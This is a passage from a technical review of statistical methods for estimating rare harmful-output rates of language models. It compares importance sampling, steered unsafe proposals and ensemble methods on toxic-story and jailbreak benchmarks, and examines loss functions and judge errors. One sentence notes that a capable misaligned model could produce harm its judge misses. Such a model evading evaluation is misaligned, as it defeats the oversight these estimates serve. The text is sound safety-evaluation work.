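A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so every moment of its weights is finite if the support condition holds. But the tail still looks heavy at realistic sample sizes. If the log weights are normal and the divergence is 10 nats, k is roughly 1.6 for 10,000 draws, so k does detect damage from length.

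The Pareto fit needs some care when the function being averaged, h, is a harm indicator. When h can be zero, Vehtari and colleagues multiply each weight by √(1 + h²) before fitting, which is a factor of 1 for harmless outputs and 1.41 for harmful ones. But with a good proposal, the harmful outputs have weights of around 10⁻⁶ and will not be among the largest, so the fit checks only the denominator of SNIS. To check the numerator, the analyst should fit the harmful weights separately, and also compute the largest weight's share and the effective sample size from those weights alone.

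Repeating the whole estimate shows how much it varies, but not whether it is right. For an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, Yang and colleagues' estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this event showed the largest improvement over direct sampling in relative mean squared error. The relative squared error is at most 1 for an estimate that is too low, but 81 for one that is ten times too high.

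### A kind of harm that leaves no trace

All these checks examine outputs the proposal produced. Suppose the target model gives two kinds of harmful answer. It complies at once with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷, and it refuses but then gives the harmful content as part of a story with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷, so its true harmful-output rate is 10⁻⁶. The proposal is an unsafe model trained to comply at once. It gives the first kind of answer half the time and the second kind with probability 10⁻⁹. Its other outputs are harmless, and within each kind, outputs have the same relative probabilities as under the target.

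Each answer that complies immediately has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁷/0.5 = 8 × 10⁻⁷. With 10,000 draws, the ordinary estimate is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 40% of the true rate. The table shows what the analyst would see.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated relative error | Large | 1% |
| Effective sample size of the harmful outputs | Far below their number | 5,000 out of 5,000 |
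| Largest share of the harmful weight | Above 1% | 0.02% |
| Tail of the harmful weights | k above 0.7 | No tail, since all are equal |
| Spread over 20 repeated runs | Large | 1% |
| Average weight of all outputs | Far from 1 | 1.00 |

The last check can reveal that a proposal has missed common outputs such as refusals, but here the missing answers account for only 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the total, far too little for the check to detect.

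The estimator is still unbiased. One run in 100,000 contains a story answer, whose weight of 6 × 10⁻⁷/10⁻⁹ = 600 raises that run's estimate to about 0.06. An analyst who saw this estimate would probably suspect a software error, but averaged over all runs, these rare, high estimates add exactly the missing 6 × 10⁻⁷.

Even the KL rule gives far too few samples here. KL(p_A, q) is 12 nats, which corresponds to about 170,000 samples, but the first story answer takes a billion draws on average. The rule works when the log weights of the target's harmful outputs cluster around their mean, and here they fall into two groups 20 nats apart. The exact condition of Beh and colleagues handles this case correctly, because the relative error vanishes only if N becomes large compared with p_A(x)/q(x) for nearly all of the target's harmful outputs. For the story answers, this ratio is 6 × 10⁸.

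A defensive mixture would rarely reveal the gap either, as in the earlier case of two kinds of harm. Harmful outputs from another source, such as red-teamers, user reports or an unsafe model built differently, are more informative. Angell and colleagues mention prompting, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's activations into simpler features) as alternatives to their steering. The proposal doesn't have to generate these outputs, because the analyst only needs to score them under both models. A story answer would have a log weight about 20 nats above those of the sampled harmful answers. For 200-token outputs, whose log weights normally vary by four or five nats, that difference is a clear warning, and the analyst can then add the model that produced the story answer to the mixture. At 1,000 tokens the normal variation may be 10 nats or more, so the same difference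 would be harder to interpret.

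## What the comparisons between methods show

Researchers have begun to compare these estimators, usually by testing their own method against rivals they set up themselves. Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing weighted ensemble sampling, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues on the same prompts with the same number of samples.

### Toxic stories

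One task was the toxic-story test described above, in which TinyStories-33M generated 20-token continuations. Each method had 14,336 samples per run. The weighted ensemble used all of them for its estimate, while the other two methods used 10,240 to learn a proposal and drew the remaining 4,096 from it. The reference value for each prompt was the fraction of 1,048,576 direct samples that were toxic.

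On the main prompt, the reference rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The average estimate over 40 runs differed from this rate by 1.0% for the best version of the weighted ensemble, 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 34.7% for the steered proposals. Liu and colleagues rank the methods mainly by this difference.

The reference isn't precise enough for such a ranking. A rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ in 1,048,576 samples means 13 toxic stories, so the reference itself has a relative error of about 28%. The averages are uncertain too. Single runs of the best version had a standard deviation of 167% of the rate, which leaves an average of 40 runs uncertain by 26%. Together, the two sources of error make differences of up to about 38% unremarkable, so all three methods agree with the reference as well as anyone could expect. (The shares of zero estimates reported for the weighted ensemble on this prompt are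 all multiples of 1/34, which suggests 34 runs rather than 40.)

The 1.0% error is also the smallest from 32 combinations of internal representation and switching point that Liu and colleagues tried on this prompt. The averages for these combinations missed the reference by 1.0% to 467.5%. With this much noise, chance alone would put the closest of 32 averages within about 1–2% of the reference.

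The spread between runs is more informative, because it can be compared with the known spread of direct sampling. At a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, estimates from 14,336 direct samples have a standard deviation of 2.94 × 10⁻⁵. The best-documented version of the weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, and squaring the ratio of the two gives the 2.16-fold gain that Liu and colleagues report. They leave the gain blank for the two proposal-based methods, but it can be calculated the same way. In the table, a value below 1 means direct sampling with the same budget would have varied less.

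| Reference rate | Toxic stories in the reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered proposals | Weighted ensemble (final-layer average, then classifier score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 2.16 |
| 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 23 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 2.48 |
| 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.02 |

Both proposal-based methods did worse than direct sampling on all three prompts. Much of the gap comes from including the samples used for training. Counting only the 4,096 samples used for the estimate raises the methods' figures by a factor of 3.5, and five of the six then exceed 1. Training was also difficult at this budget, since a set of 10,240 samples from the original model has only about a one-in-eight chance of containing a toxic story on the main prompt.

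Besides variance, an evaluator may care about how often a method returns an estimate of zero. On the main prompt, direct sampling with 14,336 samples would return zero in 84% of runs. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero in 12.5% and the steered proposals in 10.9%. An evaluator who wants some indication that the rate is positive might therefore prefer either of these two methods to direct sampling, despite their larger variance.

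A small spread can also be misleading. On the prompt with a rate of 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, the weighted ensemble that grouped texts only by classifier score had a reported gain of 23.6, by far the highest in the comparison, but its average estimate was 88% too low. The method is unbiased for any grouping, so a few very large estimates must make up the difference in the long run. The 40 runs evidently contained too few of these, which explains both the low average and the small spread. On the same prompt, random grouping came within 18% of the reference on average, closer than either proposal-based method, although 95% of its runs returned zero.

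The clearest result for the weighted ensemble comes from a different test, in which Liu and colleagues ran all the methods with a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and rescored the stored outputs. On one prompt, this raised the reference rate from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, or about 300 toxic stories, which reduced the reference error to 6%. The estimate from twisted sequential Monte Carlo was then 61% too low and the estimate from the steered proposals 58% too low, both about ten times the reference error. Three versions of the weighted ensemble that started from internal representations were within about 2% of the reference rate. An evaluator who expects the definition of harm to change therefore has a good reason to prefer samples from the original model.

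### Jailbreak requests

Liu and colleagues also used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as targets. They ran each method five times and computed the reference from 10,000 direct samples. Each run used 1,024 samples, and the proposal-based methods used 768 of these for training. The weighted ensemble that combines internal representations with the judge's score came closest to the reference in all six categories of harm for both models, with differences between 6.5% and 34.9%. It was also the fastest, taking 90 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 109 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 176 for the steered proposals.

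The harmful-output rates in these tests were high, partly because the researchers set the judge's threshold separately for each request. The table shows three of the requests sent to Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the standard deviation that a direct-sampling estimate would have with 1,024 samples.

| Reference rate | Harmful share, twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Harmful share, steered proposal | Standard deviation, weighted ensemble | Standard deviation, direct sampling |
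| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.59% | 1.56% | 2.34% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| 3.79% | 1.17% | 1.88% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| 0.25% | 0% | 0.39% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Direct sampling would have done at least as well as the special methods on the first two requests. The weighted ensemble looks better on the third, but with only five runs, its true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

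More surprisingly, the columns for the two proposals show that both produced harmful answers less often than the original model on the first two requests, although a proposal is supposed to make harm common. Whatever went wrong in training, importance sampling can't succeed with such proposals, so these results are weak evidence of how well it works with good ones. Angell and colleagues choose their steering settings once for a whole set of queries, which gives the search far more harmful answers to learn from than 768 samples for one request.

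### Path sampling against a trained proposal

Reference error matters less in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Dorman and colleagues' path sampling found no events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, while Iterative Unalignment still produced usable estimates. Path sampling's failure to find an event would be clear whether the event's true rate was 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The result seems to conflict with Dorman and colleagues' estimates of probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴. One possible explanation is that readability changes gradually as a chain rewrites parts of a text, whereas other events, probably including harmful compliance, may require a change too large for any small rewrite to make. Another is that some of the far-tail estimates are wrong, which direct sampling could not check.

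### Estimates that direct sampling can't check

Angell and colleagues' check against 10,000 direct samples per query works well for rates above about 10⁻³, where the direct sample contains ten or more harmful answers. It can't confirm the smallest estimates. At an estimated rate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², 10,000 samples would contain 5 × 10⁻⁸ harmful answers on average, and finding none would show only that the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

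This affects how one should read the paraphrase experiment. For Phi-4, the most harmful rewording of that query had an estimated rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times the estimate for the original wording, but direct sampling could confirm only a factor of about five. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same query was exactly zero in its original wording and 0.14 in its worst paraphrase. Importance sampling tends to underestimate the rate when the proposal misses a kind of harm, so an estimate of zero or 10⁻¹² is better read as a sign that sampling from this proposal found almost nothing than as a measured rate.

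For Olmo-3-7B, leaving out the queries with no harm in the direct sample removes 82% of them and leaves about 56 of 313. It also biases the reference upwards, because the smallest fraction that can remain is one in 10,000. The average reference among the queries that remain is

μ / (1 − (1 − μ)^10,000)

If a comparison leaves out queries with no harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples, the direct estimates for the remaining queries are too high on average. For a true rate of 10⁻⁴, the average estimate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. For 10⁻⁵ it is 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, more than ten times too high, and for 10⁻⁶ it is a hundred times too high. A perfect estimator would therefore appear to underestimate the rarest harms, and one biased upwards might appear accurate. The exclusion can also hide serious errors. If importance sampling gave a rate of 1% for a query with no harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples, the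 estimate would almost certainly be wrong, but the comparison would leave it out.

A better check with the same data would be to group the queries by their weighted estimates and pool the direct samples within each group, including those without any harm. A hundred queries with estimates near 10⁻⁵ have a million direct samples in total, which should contain about ten harmful answers. This would test rates at least ten times lower than single queries allow. The analyst could use half of the weighted samples for grouping and the other half for the comparison, so that chance errors in the estimates don't determine which group a query joins.

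### How to score an estimate

Any comparison also needs a measure of error. The usual squared error is unsuitable for rates that span many orders of magnitude, because a method that always returned zero would score better than one whose estimates were always ten times too high.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate μ and an estimate μ̂ it is

μ/μ̂ − log(μ/μ̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated and true rates, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. Underestimates give a larger loss than overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but the fit uses the true rates, which are unknown in a real evaluation.

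*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a family of losses that remains finite:

μ^(α−2) ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, for t from μ to μ̂

The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalises both equally, and higher values penalise underestimates more. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and α = 0 gives the squared error divided by 2μ². A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, where it roughly equals the loss for an estimate of ε. An optional extra factor gives more weight to the rarest events.

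The choice of ε therefore matters for methods that often return zero. Angell and colleagues similarly raise all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value before comparing methods on a logarithmic scale. For a query with a rate of 10⁻³, 500 direct samples contain no harmful outputs 61% of the time, and the estimate used in the comparison is then a thousand times too low. With a floor of 10⁻⁴, it would be ten times too low. Some of the measured advantage of importance sampling over direct sampling therefore depends on the floor.

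Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error, which is the number of orders of magnitude of the true value within which 95% of a method's estimates fall. Overestimates and underestimates count equally. One extreme run doesn't dominate the score, but regular failures raise it, and a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs has an infinite error. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, Iterative Unalignment had an average quantile log error of 1.2 with 128 samples per estimate, so most estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

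Two imaginary methods show how much the rule matters. The first always gives estimates ten times too high. The second is exactly right 90% of the time and a hundred times too low otherwise.

| Score | Always ten times too high | Right 90% of the time, otherwise a hundred times too low | Better method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error of the average estimate | 900% | 10% | Second |
| Relative squared error | 81 | 0.1 | Second |
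| Squared error in orders of magnitude | 1 | 0.4 | Second |
| Shifted-power loss, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | Second |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.4 | 9.4 | First |
| Quantile log error | 1 | 2 | First |

The first method may well be safer for deciding whether to release a model, because its errors lead to unnecessary caution, whereas the second would occasionally report a rate of 10⁻⁸ when the true rate is 10⁻⁶. A team with limited time to investigate many possible failures might prefer the second.

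### Rankings that reverse

The same reversal happens with real estimators. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares four of them on Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's top choice. Two are Wu and Hilton's importance samplers, the third is their method of recombining parts of recorded activations, and the fourth is the paper's own method of splitting in activation space.

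With α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination had the lowest loss on all three. On the one-layer model, its average loss was 7.9, compared with 670 for splitting. Recombination usually overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events, which adds little to this loss, while splitting sometimes underestimates them by several orders of magnitude.

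The two importance samplers had losses between 84,000 and 540,000 at α = 2, because they often returned zero. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, these samplers did better than recombination, largely because a fitted correction replaced the zeros with positive values. An evaluator without access to the true rates could not have fitted that correction and would have been left with the zeros.

Rankings also vary with rarity. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lower loss on all three models for tokens with rates of roughly 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁸. For tokens more common than about 5 × 10⁻⁷, recombination was better on the two larger models. Even this benchmark's reference rates are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since 2³² random prompts contain only about four instances of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which gives a relative error of 48%. When the paper repeats the comparison without the least reliable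 tokens, splitting no longer leads consistently under the version of the loss that weights all rates equally.

On the two-layer model, splitting also took far longer than recombination, at 408 seconds per token compared with 1.3. Repeating the runs would do little to reduce the error. When the researchers ran each method five times on the same tokens, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error, with error measured in orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the error was specific to the token and recurred in every run, so close agreement between runs is almost no evidence of accuracy here.

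### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

Token events have one great advantage for testing: software can tell without error whether they happened. Harm requires a judge, and at low rates the judge's mistakes can outnumber the harmful outputs. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Every estimator that relies on the judge then converges to the flagged rate,

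sμ + f(1 − μ)

If the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and a judge catches all harmful outputs but also flags one harmless output in 10,000, the flagged rate is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and 99% of the flagged outputs are false alarms. A better sampling method estimates the flagged rate more precisely, but that rate is still about a hundred times the harmful-output rate. At low rates, missed harm distorts the estimate less than false alarms do, because a judge that misses a fifth of all harmful outputs lowers the estimate by only a fifth.

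The false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ is only an illustration, but Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment gives a rough idea of a real judge's rate. They sampled 10,000 answers per query from Olmo-3-7B, and the judge flagged at least one answer for 17.9% of the queries. If false alarms were equally likely on every query, a rate above 2 × 10⁻⁵ would have produced more flagged queries than that, even if the model had never given a harmful answer. A judge at this limit would still raise about 20 false alarms for every harmful output at μ = 10⁻⁶. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that its judge doesn't detect.

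An analyst can in principle subtract the false alarms, but this is rarely practical. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% would require knowing f to within 10⁻⁷, which is one part in a thousand of f. Measuring f that precisely takes a million false alarms, and therefore 10¹⁰ outputs known to be harmless. Direct sampling could estimate μ with the same 10% precision from a hundredth as many outputs, if someone could label them correctly.

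Importance weights offer a more practical remedy. Suppose half of the proposal's outputs are harmful, and the relative frequencies within the harmful and harmless groups match the target's. Each harmful output then has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and each harmless one a weight of about 2. A sample of 10,000 contains about 5,000 harmful outputs and an average of 0.5 false alarms (harmless outputs flagged as harmful). In 61% of samples, no false alarm occurs and the estimate is close to the true harm rate of 10⁻⁶. One false alarm raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, so a small sample is usually more accurate than a very large one.

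Each false alarm in this example has a million times the weight of a harmful output, which makes it easy to find. A sample of 100,000 would contain about five false alarms, few enough for a person to read, while a direct sample large enough to contain 100 harmful outputs would contain 10,000 false alarms. If one of the heavily weighted outputs is in fact harmful, it probably belongs to a kind of harm that the proposal missed, and finding it is more useful than removing a false alarm.

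The weights can't be used to detect the judge's mistakes on texts that the proposal favours. An unsafe model used as the proposal may write many answers that comply with a harmful request but contain nothing useful. If the judge flags them, their weights look like those of really harmful answers. The analyst therefore also needs a person or a stronger judge to check a random sample of the flagged outputs with ordinary weights.

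### The missing test of self-normalisation

None of the studies described so far uses SNIS to estimate the harmful-output rate of a language-model distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and the toxic-story comparison all use ordinary importance sampling with exact probabilities. Loula and colleagues apply self-normalised weights to a target with an unknown constant, but to generate text that follows a grammar.

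Two studies use methods close to self-normalised importance sampling (SNIS), because the normalising constant of their proposal distribution is unknown. Dorman and colleagues estimate the constants of their tilted distributions with MBAR. Wu and Hilton's Markov chain sampler is effectively SNIS, though they don't call it that. It is one of the two importance samplers that often returned zero in the activation-space comparison. Its estimate is zero only when the chain produces no instance of the event, and the ordinary importance sampling estimate would then be zero too, so these zeros aren't evidence against self-normalising.

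The predicted strengths and weaknesses of SNIS for language models therefore rest on theory and on experiments in other fields. A direct test is feasible when harmful outputs are only moderately rare. The natural target is a system that redraws until a filter passes the output, with a harmful-output rate near 10⁻⁴. Four million delivered outputs would contain about 400 harmful ones, giving a reference estimate of the rate with a relative error of 5%. If an equal mixture of the original model and an unsafe one behaves as the earlier calculation assumed, each SNIS estimate with a 10% error would need about 530 samples, so a hundred repetitions would need 53,000. Running separate proposals for the numerator and the denominator with the same total number of samples would show whether their theoretical advantage holds when the unsafe model's harmful answers differ from the target's.
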